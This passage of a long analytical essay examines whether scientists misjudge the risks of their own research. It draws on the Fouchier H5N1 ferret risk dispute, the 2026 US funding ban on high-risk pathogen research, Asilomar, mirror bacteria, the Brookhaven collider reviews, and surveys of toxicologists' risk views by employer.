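Lipsitch and Inglesby replied in the same issue. Their main statistical objection was to Fouchier's inference from the absence of viral infections. If the true rate is *p* per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in *n* laboratory-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%. That is close to the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace.

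Even 0.15% is too low as an upper limit, because many of the 2,044 laboratory-years came from laboratories that worked on bacteria or at safety levels other than 3. If only 500 came from level 3 virus laboratories, for example, the limit would be 0.6%. Fouchier acknowledged that mixing safety levels made the rate look too low, but used the mixed total anyway. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) also wrote in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that they knew of no evidence that people who work with bacteria have more accidents than people who work with viruses.

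They argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice. Many workers in the CDC data had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the recorded infections were partly those that occurred despite these measures, yet Fouchier reduced the rate again for vaccines and drugs. They estimated that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, far below Fouchier's figure of 100.

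Airtight boxes and trained staff also give no protection once material has left the laboratory by mistake. In all three of the CDC accidents publicised in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of level 3 containment. They wrongly believed samples of anthrax and Ebola were no longer infectious, and they did not know that a sample of a milder influenza virus contained H5N1. The people who then handled the material had no reason to take special precautions.

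Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that accidents often go unreported too, and that reviewers had singled out the Netherlands for poor surveillance of laboratory infections. They also cited Ord and colleagues' argument that a tiny calculated risk may matter less than the chance that the calculation is wrong. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's analysis was badly wrong, and the true risk in that case was 1 in 10,000 per year, the low end of the critics' range, the total risk would be 1 in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times his highest figure.

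### How dangerous the ferret viruses were

Fouchier's account of the virus changed. In 2011 he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2015 he argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people, and that its death rate would be far below 60%. He noted that none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that six such ferrets were too few to rule out a death rate of 46%. All six ferrets that received the virus directly in the windpipe died.

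Critics suspected that Fouchier had changed his description to make the experiments look safer. It's hard to tell which description was closer to what he believed. Scientists have a reason to make a discovery sound important when they announce it, and to make the research sound safe when its funding has been paused. Fouchier disclosed in his letter that he received European and American funding for this research. Lipsitch was not neutral either, because he had already co-written an article calling for alternatives to it, but his own work did not depend on the outcome.

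The argument about ferrets also weakens the case for the research, whose supporters said that health officials could watch wild viruses for the mutations found in ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which 25% of ferret-adapted viruses are dangerous to people and 75% are weakened. The risk of a pandemic would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the mutations would be false alarms. Fouchier thought the experiments were useful even if the viruses spread poorly in people. He compared them to studies of the immune system in mice, from which scientists learn general principles that they must check before applying them to humans.

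### Fouchier's defence

That April, in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) accepted three of the objections. He agreed that his factor of 10 for containment was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird influenza viruses scientists were studying, and that no biosafety measure can stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of a laboratory. He maintained that the CDC accidents were irrelevant to his figures because nobody had caught an infection from them. He also said that many of his critics' arguments applied equally to natural pathogens, so they did not justify restricting one line of research.

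His strongest point is that the critics had used an average for laboratories that were mostly less well protected than his. They had acknowledged this and left it to impartial assessors to decide how much his precautions reduced the risk. It is reasonable to think the risk in Rotterdam was well below 0.01% per year, but his evidence does not support a figure anywhere near one event in 33 billion years.

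Fouchier also cited a decade of influenza transmission studies without a recorded infection. He thought just over a handful of laboratories had made bird influenza viruses transmissible through the air. Six laboratories working for ten years would make 60 laboratory-years. At the critics' rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, we would expect about 0.1 infections, so both sides would have predicted a record with none.

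He argued that nature was far more likely than a laboratory to cause the next pandemic, since natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. This is true even on his critics' figures: six laboratories, each with a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, would add 0.06% to 0.6% to a natural risk of about 3% per year. But this justifies the experiments only if their benefits, such as helping to prevent natural pandemics, outweigh the added risk.

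### Klotz's calculation and the Gryphon assessment

Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington objected that Fouchier had considered only one laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, calculated the chance of at least one infection in *n* laboratories over *y* years:

E = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿʸ

With 30 laboratories and ten years, an infection rate of 0.2% gives a 45% chance of at least one infection. A rate ten times lower gives 5.8%, and Fouchier's rate of one in a million gives 0.03%. Klotz then assumed that 10% of infections would cause a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. Even with Fouchier's infection rate, this comes to 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers with that many expected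 deaths.

Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate but not his estimate of spread, so this concedes less to Fouchier than it seems. With Fouchier's highest figure for spread, the 4,200 expected deaths fall to about one. Fouchier also thought 30 laboratories was far too many. Klotz treated every infection as an escape into the community, whereas Merler and colleagues note that none of the 11 infections reported to the CDC from 2004 to 2010 spread to another person. But zero out of 11 is compatible with as many as 24% of such infections spreading, and none of the 11 was influenza.

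The US government had meanwhile commissioned a risk assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which produced a draft of about a thousand pages in late 2015 and a final version in 2016. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, quotes and criticises the draft's accident figures. For seasonal influenza, Gryphon estimated that 2% of laboratory infections would cause a local outbreak and that 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics, which means about 0.4% of infections would start a pandemic.

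Gryphon had much less evidence for the infection rate. It knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, so it calculated the risk as if three had gone unreported. The infection rate would then be 0.15% per laboratory-year, and all the laboratories together would cause one pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz doubted that the true number of infections was zero. Researchers who catch seasonal influenza in the laboratory may have no symptoms, or may think they caught it from a family member or a stranger on the bus.

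The draft gives some support to each side of the earlier dispute. Gryphon noted that people overfill centrifuge tubes equally often whatever the tubes contain, which counts against Fouchier's decision to exclude bacterial infections. But it also estimated that infections were 3% as likely in a SARS laboratory as in a seasonal influenza laboratory. This suggests that better containment could plausibly reduce the risk by a large factor, though most seasonal influenza laboratories operated at level 2, while Fouchier applied his factor of 10 to figures he took to represent level 3.

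Klotz applied Gryphon's figure for SARS laboratories to altered bird influenza viruses and got the result in the second row below.

| Estimate | Infections per laboratory-year | Chance of spread | Combined risk per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Klotz, with Fouchier's infection rate | 0.0001% | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
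| Fouchier | less than 0.0001% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

Gryphon's figures give a risk more than 500 times lower than the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but 6,000 times higher than the high end of Fouchier's. So the critics' illustrative estimate may well have been too high for the best laboratories. Fouchier differs most from the others on spread, where his highest figure is more than 100 times lower than Gryphon's.

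Klotz thought that Gryphon's 0.4% figure for spread should be about 50 times higher. The better reason to doubt the figure is a model Klotz cited, in which a single infected person starts a pandemic 10% to 30% of the time. Klotz also argued that one infected researcher could start a pandemic without a local outbreak first, but this objection is weak as stated, since every pandemic begins with an outbreak somewhere.

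No known pandemic has come from a ferret experiment, so we cannot calculate a forecast error for any of these estimates. The most relevant historical case is the H1N1 influenza that reappeared in 1977 after a 20-year absence. Osterholm was convinced that it had leaked from a Russian laboratory working on a vaccine. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories at the time had few of the protections his had. If Osterholm is right, the 1977 epidemic shows that research can release an influenza virus, but we cannot use it to estimate how often a modern high-security laboratory would do so.

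### Disagreement among virologists

Virologists disagreed about the risks of the ferret experiments. Simon Wain-Hobson of the Pasteur Institute in Paris publicly opposed them and warned in *Nature* in 2013 that the dangers of engineering H5N1 would not go away. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the biosecurity board, complained in 2012 that Fouchier's milder description of the virus did not match his paper. Imperiale was hardly an opponent of the field, since he also co-wrote a 2014 article criticising the use of apocalyptic scenarios in the debate. Peter Palese, a prominent influenza researcher, questioned how well ferrets represent people and thought it was still unclear whether H5N1 could spread efficiently among humans.

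We cannot infer what virologists in general believe from a few well-known virologists or from the 22 who wanted to extend the experiments to H7N9. Lipsitch and Inglesby described this kind of research as a tiny part of experimental work on infectious disease. So most virologists are probably not insiders in the strict sense, though they may share colleagues and funders with those who are.

### US policy from 2017 to the 2026 funding ban

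The government ended the funding pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky projects individually. In 2024 it combined this system with its rules on research that others could misuse. President Trump ordered a stricter approach in May 2025, and funding agencies suspended projects that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the policy, puts the number at 40. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

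The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the earlier rules with a ban on federal funding. The ban applies to research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
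- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The 2011 ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under the ban, because they were designed to make a bird virus spread between mammals. Fouchier's airtight boxes would not exempt them. The definition depends on what an experiment might produce and how much harm that could do. The chance of an escape from a particular laboratory, which was the main subject of the 2015 dispute, therefore no longer decides whether the work can go ahead.

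Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still be funded if a new independent body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, finds that it falls outside the ban. But the scientist applying for funding still makes the first judgment, and must state in writing whether the project might meet the definition. The body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which applicants answer no. A scientist or institution that makes a false statement can lose federal funding for up to five years.

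The ban covers only federal funding, so a privately funded American laboratory, or a European one with European funding, could still do the work. The government has asked a working group to consider rules for private research.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who had wanted tighter rules were unhappy with the wording. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous'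 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Other infectious disease and biosafety specialists made similar objections in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

Much depends on how funding agencies interpret the definition. The policy gave them until 18 October to set up the independent body and until 17 November to publish guidance. The projects suspended in 2025 must wait for both, according to *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. In August NIH also proposed replacing the biosafety guidelines it introduced after the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The replacement described in its *Request for Comment*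 (2026) would cover all biological hazards and remove some requirements for low-risk work.

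## Cases where scientists raised the alarm about their own work

Fouchier defended his influenza experiments against critics who had no part in them. But in the 1970s, the biologists who had invented genetic engineering asked scientists worldwide to stop some kinds of experiments with it. In 2024, a group that included people who had hoped to build mirror-image bacteria asked for a ban on building them. These cases, and a mixed one from particle physics, test whether insiders generally underestimate the risks of their work.

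### Paul Berg's halted experiment and the moratorium

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, where the cancer researcher Robert Pollack feared that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing DNA among people. Berg was indignant when Pollack complained, but he gave up that part of the work, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

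Berg's way of making recombinant DNA, which joins pieces from different organisms, was slow and difficult. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way, and other scientists began asking for the materials. Some wanted to do the experiment Berg had abandoned, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes him as saying he was "really shocked". Many of the newcomers were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had not learned microbiologists' safety habits, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

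In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind might make bacteria toxic or resistant to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal tumour viruses. They wrote that they were concerned about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists objected, but everyone observed the moratorium.

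In February 1975, more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. On the last evening, lawyers told them that they could be personally liable for accidents. The next morning, the organisers proposed that most research resume under four levels of precaution, with the most dangerous experiments still off limits. Nearly everyone agreed, but Stanley Cohen and James Watson voted against. Watson had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium and now thought himself a "jackass" for doing so. NIH then made similar rules a condition of its funding.

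### What the biologists believed

In 2015 Berg recalled that the members of his committee had privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though none of them could say the risk was zero. If so, they sounded more worried in public than they were in private, the opposite of the tobacco companies. But he said this forty years later, after the technique had proved safe. In February 1978 he wrote in a draft letter that four years of research without any sign of harm had "strikingly altered our assessment", which suggests he had been more worried in 1974 than he later remembered. He never published the letter, because Congress was already losing interest in regulating the research.

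Berg and Singer (1995) concluded in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. Laboratories had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, no accidents in a million experiments would be compatible with a rate as high as about 3 in a million. That limit applies to ordinary experiments and is less informative about the kinds that worried Berg's committee most.

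Berg later said they had "overestimated the risks" but had been sensible to be careful when they had no data. Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that someone can reasonably urge caution about a danger they think is unlikely. Nobody on the committee gave a probability, so we can't calculate how far off they were.

The scientists at Asilomar were too optimistic about one of their safeguards. They recommended using bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and microbiologists soon produced strains of *E. coli* that lacked genes for making essential nutrients. The Harvard geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that these strains could survive by getting the nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* cells that had broken open.

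The scientists also seem to have been biased about their own experiments. Grace writes that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser of the meeting, all noticed that people thought their own work was safe but agreed that other people's might not be. This could be because people know more about their own experiments, but Berg blamed self-interest, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

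### Who controlled the decision

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments". He thought society should make that judgment. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the meeting mainly considered the experiments its participants wanted to do. The organisers had excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people. Critics also objected that the meeting included few experts in public health or the environment.

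Other critics thought the organisers had pushed through too many restrictions. Henry Bourne, relying on what Cohen and Boyer told him, wrote that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some scientists were afraid to vote as they wished.

The organisers wanted to keep the government out. Singer wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". She and Berg later counted the absence of restrictive national laws as a success. They said they had deliberately left ethics off the agenda because time was short and the applications that raised ethical questions were still remote. Wanting to avoid regulation gave the organisers a reason to look responsible by admitting the risk openly, but also a reason to look more in control than they were.

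The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a partial check on the scientists' judgment. In 1976 it halted the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for three months and set up a review board of residents, including a nun and a community activist. After hearing more than 100 hours of testimony, the board made recommendations that led the city to turn NIH's guidelines into local law. So people with no stake in the research accepted much the same safety rules as the scientists, though they had to rely on scientists to explain the hazards.

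### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, every such molecule would be reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They wrote that some of them had themselves had the long-term goal of creating such bacteria. Most of the 38 had at first doubted that the danger was serious. The group also included Thomas Inglesby, who had worked with Lipsitch to estimate the risk of the influenza experiments.

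The immune system recognises and breaks down invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues therefore argued that mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria might also find food, because *E. coli* and many other bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala and colleagues gave no probability, but said they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

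They recommended prohibiting research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also wanted governments to consider monitoring sales of some of the ingredients. They did not trust containment, because once a deliberately weakened strain existed, someone could fairly easily remove the safeguards. But they did not want new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

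Two of the signatories estimated in Think Global Health that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to build one, though the European Union, the United States and China have funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

Some scientists are much less worried. One expert interviewed for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making mirror life. That is a weak objection to a warning about something at least ten years away. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, made a better one, that nobody knows whether such organisms could survive outside very controlled conditions. Researchers can test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules,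 but they would need the organism itself to test it completely.

Concern has since spread to research with other aims. In late 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned that such work might inadvertently make a mirror cell easier to build. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, and noted that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The American funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror life. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect it.

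### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven was built to smash gold nuclei together. In 1999 a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned strangelets as another possible danger. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", yet the press seized on it. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes the irony that Wilczek had been trying to reassure people. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind his dismissal of the black hole risk.

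Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that a catastrophe would require four unlikely things to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make such lumps, and the lumps carry a negative charge.

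The reviewers supported this theory with evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface without destroying it. The collider would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. But gold nuclei are heavier than iron and much rarer in cosmic rays, so the reviewers had to make assumptions about how strangelets form. Depending on the assumptions, the highest risk compatible with the Moon's survival ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

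*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999), the review that CERN published, used the rate at which stars explode to set an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk. It concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

### Kent's objection

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, got his figure of 120 deaths by multiplying that limit by the world's population:

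2 in 100 million × 6 billion people = 120 expected deaths

The 2 in 100 million covers the collider's whole ten-year run, so it amounts to 120 expected deaths, or 12 per year. The weakest of the limits based on the Moon gives 60,000 expected deaths over the same ten years. These numbers are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. But anyone who relies on an upper limit alone should ask whether a risk that high would be acceptable. Kent thought no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

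He derived his own limit of one in a quadrillion per year from British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Killing six billion people would be roughly a billion times worse, so he set his limit a billion times lower.

The reviewers had made elementary mistakes about what their limits showed. Dar and his colleagues wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But their limit on the risk was 2 in 100 million for each ten-year run, which over 50 million runs is compatible with a 63% chance of destroying the earth. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the physicists wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds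 for strangelet production at RHIC*, observed that their position had changed considerably. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to the first version in April 2003.

Alvaro de Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the number of people on earth, but regulators routinely compare risks this way. Other physicists suggested comparing the collider with the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion per year. The limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 in a billion per year, so it narrowly fails that test too. Kent also doubted that a natural danger can justify adding an avoidable one.

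Jaffe and colleagues' better defence was that their case rested on theory and did not need the cosmic-ray limits. Kent did not dispute the theory, so his objection shows that the collider's reviewers had overstated how reassuring part of their evidence was, but not that the collider was dangerous. Kent was not entirely independent himself, since he thanked CERN for financial support.

### The conditions compared

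| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria | Brookhaven collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the question came | In 1971, before Berg's planned experiment, and again in 1973, as soon as the technique became easy | 10 to 30 years before anyone could build one | The year before the collider started |
| Did careers depend on the work? | Yes, for many of those who called for the pause | Hardly, since no known group is trying to build one | Yes, at the laboratory, but less for the reviewers |
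| Alternatives | Other experiments and weakened bacteria | Making mirror molecules chemically | More theory and cautious trial experiments, at the cost of delay |
| What the scientists did | Paused for seven months, then resumed under rules | Asked for a ban | Reviewed the risk and went ahead |

Berg, Cohen and Boyer called for a pause even though they had a stake in the work, but they expected to resume, and the pause was short. The scientists who signed the mirror bacteria warning asked for a ban that would last unless compelling evidence showed the danger was much smaller than they feared, but most of them would have to give up very little. None of the three cases involved scientists permanently giving up work that their careers depended on.

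Money might have made the 1974 moratorium harder to agree on. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two years later, and Berg believed the prospect of commercial products eventually ended talk of banning the research.

Raising a question early does not guarantee agreement either. Since about 2005, scientists who search for extraterrestrial life have argued over whether sending messages into space could attract hostile aliens. AI Impacts reports that some asked for a pause, but that the field never agreed on rules.

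Insiders do not always underestimate risk. Berg's committee overestimated it, and some people who once hoped to build mirror bacteria now fear them more than outsiders such as Robinson do, though nobody can yet tell who is right. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that scientists tend to be too confident about the particular project they want to carry out. The biologists of the 1970s trusted their own experiments more than their colleagues', and the physicists who reviewed the collider at first called a weak limit comfortable. Berg was an exception because he gave up an experiment of his own, but only after someone from outside his laboratory had objected.

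## Surveys comparing risk judgments by employer

Case histories can show that insiders sometimes judge a risk differently from outside experts, but not how often. Surveys can help if members of one profession who work for companies, universities and governments all answer the same questions. A difference in risk judgment between these groups is called an affiliation effect.

Much of the evidence comes from toxicologists, who study how chemicals harm living things. Company toxicologists are roughly insiders and those at universities outside experts, but a company toxicologist may have no connection with the chemical in question, and a university toxicologist may have industry funding.

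### Three surveys of toxicologists

In 1988 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology. They published the full results in 1992 and also wrote a shorter account, *Intuitive Toxicology*, on which Kraus is listed under her later name, Neil. *Intuitive Toxicology* reports answers from 170 toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, but gives no response rate. The questions covered how far harm depends on dose, whether animal and bacterial tests predict harm to people, and what respondents thought of chemicals and of efforts to reduce their risks.

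Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues then repeated much of the survey in Canada and Britain. In March 1993 they wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, and 150 (31%) replied (*Intuitive Toxicology II*, 1995). In January 1994 they wrote to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, and 312 (36%) replied (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). With response rates this low, the respondents may not be typical of their profession.

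Toxicologists with different employers disagreed most clearly about the statement that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the share who agreed.

| Employer | United States, 1988 | Canada, 1993 | Britain, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 22% | 42.1% | 29.7% |
| University | 48.9% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Government | 52.7% | 56.4% | 35.2% |

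Industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in all three countries, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the difference between industry and universities shrank from 27 percentage points in the United States to 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The American result had stood out from a long questionnaire, and results noticed this way often shrink in repeat studies. Neither the Canadian nor the British difference would be convincing by itself. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so that difference has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the margin for the British difference is about 13 points.

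Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general about as much as university toxicologists did in Canada, and more than they did in Britain. When Slovic and colleagues asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, 68% of industry toxicologists in Canada agreed, compared with 72% of those at universities. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 37% of those at universities. When the question specified that a test had found cancer, agreement among industry toxicologists fell by 26 points in Canada and 22 in Britain. Among university toxicologists, it fell by 13 points in Canada and rose by 2 in Britain.

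There is a scientific reason to trust animal tests less when they find harm, although doing so also looks like bias. Laboratories give animals very high doses, which can cause tumours by damaging cells in ways that ordinary exposure would not. In the British survey, 86% of all the toxicologists agreed that such effects lead animal studies to overestimate the cancer risk to people. This does not explain why those in industry were more sceptical than the rest, but they had more experience of testing, so they may have seen more results that they considered false alarms.

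### Sex, worldview and country

The British toxicologists also rated the health risk from 29 hazards. University toxicologists tended to give the highest ratings. For six hazards, the share who saw a moderate or high risk was more than 15 percentage points higher among university toxicologists than among those in industry. Industry toxicologists might have been defending their employers on three of these, which were prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution in the workplace. But the other three were alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors, and a chemical company has little reason to care what its staff think about suntanning. Loyalty to an employer therefore cannot easily explain the whole pattern. People who are relaxed about risk in general may be more likely to work in industry.

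Women saw more risk than men in both the Canadian and British surveys. In Britain, they were more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 hazards as moderate or high risks. Women made up 38% of the university toxicologists who replied and 23% of those in industry, so sex could explain part of the difference between the two groups, though probably a small part. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to consider a hazard serious, the different mix of men and women would produce a difference between employers of only 0.15 × 20, or 3 points.

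Slovic and colleagues also asked about worldviews, meaning general attitudes to society and technology. Canadian toxicologists tended to see more risk if they thought people in authority abuse their power, or that treating people more equally would solve problems. These links were weak, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.20, so the two attitudes account for only about 6% and 4% of the variation in risk ratings.

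Toxicologists' answers differed by country about as much as by employer. Overall, 51% of Canadian toxicologists agreed with the statement about cancer in animals, compared with 35% of British ones. British university toxicologists were slightly less likely to agree than Canadian toxicologists in industry.

Toxicologists disagreed even when they all had the same evidence. Slovic and colleagues showed them results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strongly each study suggested that it causes cancer. Only eight people in each of the two countries matched an American expert panel's judgment on all four. In Canada, women and people who saw a high risk from nuclear power tended to find the evidence stronger. Slovic and colleagues do not list employer among the predictors of these judgments in either country, but they do not report the answers by employer.

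### Testing chemicals for effects on behaviour

A more recent survey shows much larger affiliation effects. *Perceptions about the use of behavioral (eco)toxicology to protect human health* (Ford, Ågerstrand and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about pollutants that alter the behaviour of people or wildlife. Between July and November 2023, the researchers invited members of 18 scientific societies, and 166 scientists from 27 countries responded, about half of them from the United States. The invitations went out through the societies, so there is no response rate. The Australian Research Council and Formas, a Swedish research council, funded the study.

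The table gives the share of scientists who agreed with each statement. The industry group includes consultants.

| Statement | University | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminants can affect wildlife behaviour | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| Contaminants are affecting wildlife behaviour | 91% | 76% | 52% |
| We understand the risks to wildlife and human behaviour | 29% | 21% | 7% |
| Behavioural experiments are reliable | 76% | 68% | 30% |
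| Regulators should consider effects on behaviour | 80% | 91% | 30% |

Nearly everyone accepted that contaminants can change behaviour, but industry scientists were much less likely to think that this was already happening or that regulators should consider it. Differences this large on those two questions and on reliability would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 surveys. University and government scientists mostly gave similar answers.

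Industry scientists were also the least likely to think that anyone understands the risks, so they were not simply complacent. Many doubted that behavioural tests would help. For example, 63% disagreed that changes in behaviour are easy to link to growth, reproduction, survival or population size, compared with 23% of university scientists. Of the industry scientists, 33% disagreed that regulators should consider behaviour and 37% were neutral.

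Industry scientists may also have had a financial reason for doubt. Regulators generally base a chemical's safety limit on the most sensitive test available, so adding a more sensitive one can lead to tighter restrictions or a ban. The survey did not ask about motives, but Alex Ford, who led it, said he worried that industry feared higher costs and might "uncover effects they'd rather not have to address", according to the University of Portsmouth's *New research exposes divide between industry scientists and academic scientists* (2025).

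Unfamiliarity with the tests explains only part of the difference. Among university scientists, 67% had worked with behavioural tests, compared with 40% in industry. Scientists who had worked with the tests were more likely to call them reliable (76% against 42%), so the difference in experience would account for about 9 of the 46 percentage points between universities and industry on reliability. Government scientists were only slightly more likely than industry scientists to have worked with the tests (48%), but they were three times as likely to want regulators to consider behaviour.

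University scientists have interests of their own. Those who study animal behaviour stand to gain if regulators require behavioural tests, and Ford and colleagues acknowledge that such scientists may be biased in favour of their field. Ford and colleagues want these tests to become standard in chemical safety checks, so they have a position in the debate they surveyed.

### Nuclear scientists

Scientists' risk judgments also vary by employer outside toxicology. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, analysed the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than business consultants, federal employees and staff of private research laboratories did. This difference was independent of field, though life scientists also saw more risk than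 physicists, chemists and engineers.

The data almost certainly come from a survey described in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991), because that survey included the same number of scientists. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for the survey. The researchers wrote to 1,513 randomly chosen members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. The response rate was 67%, about twice that of the Canadian and British toxicology surveys.

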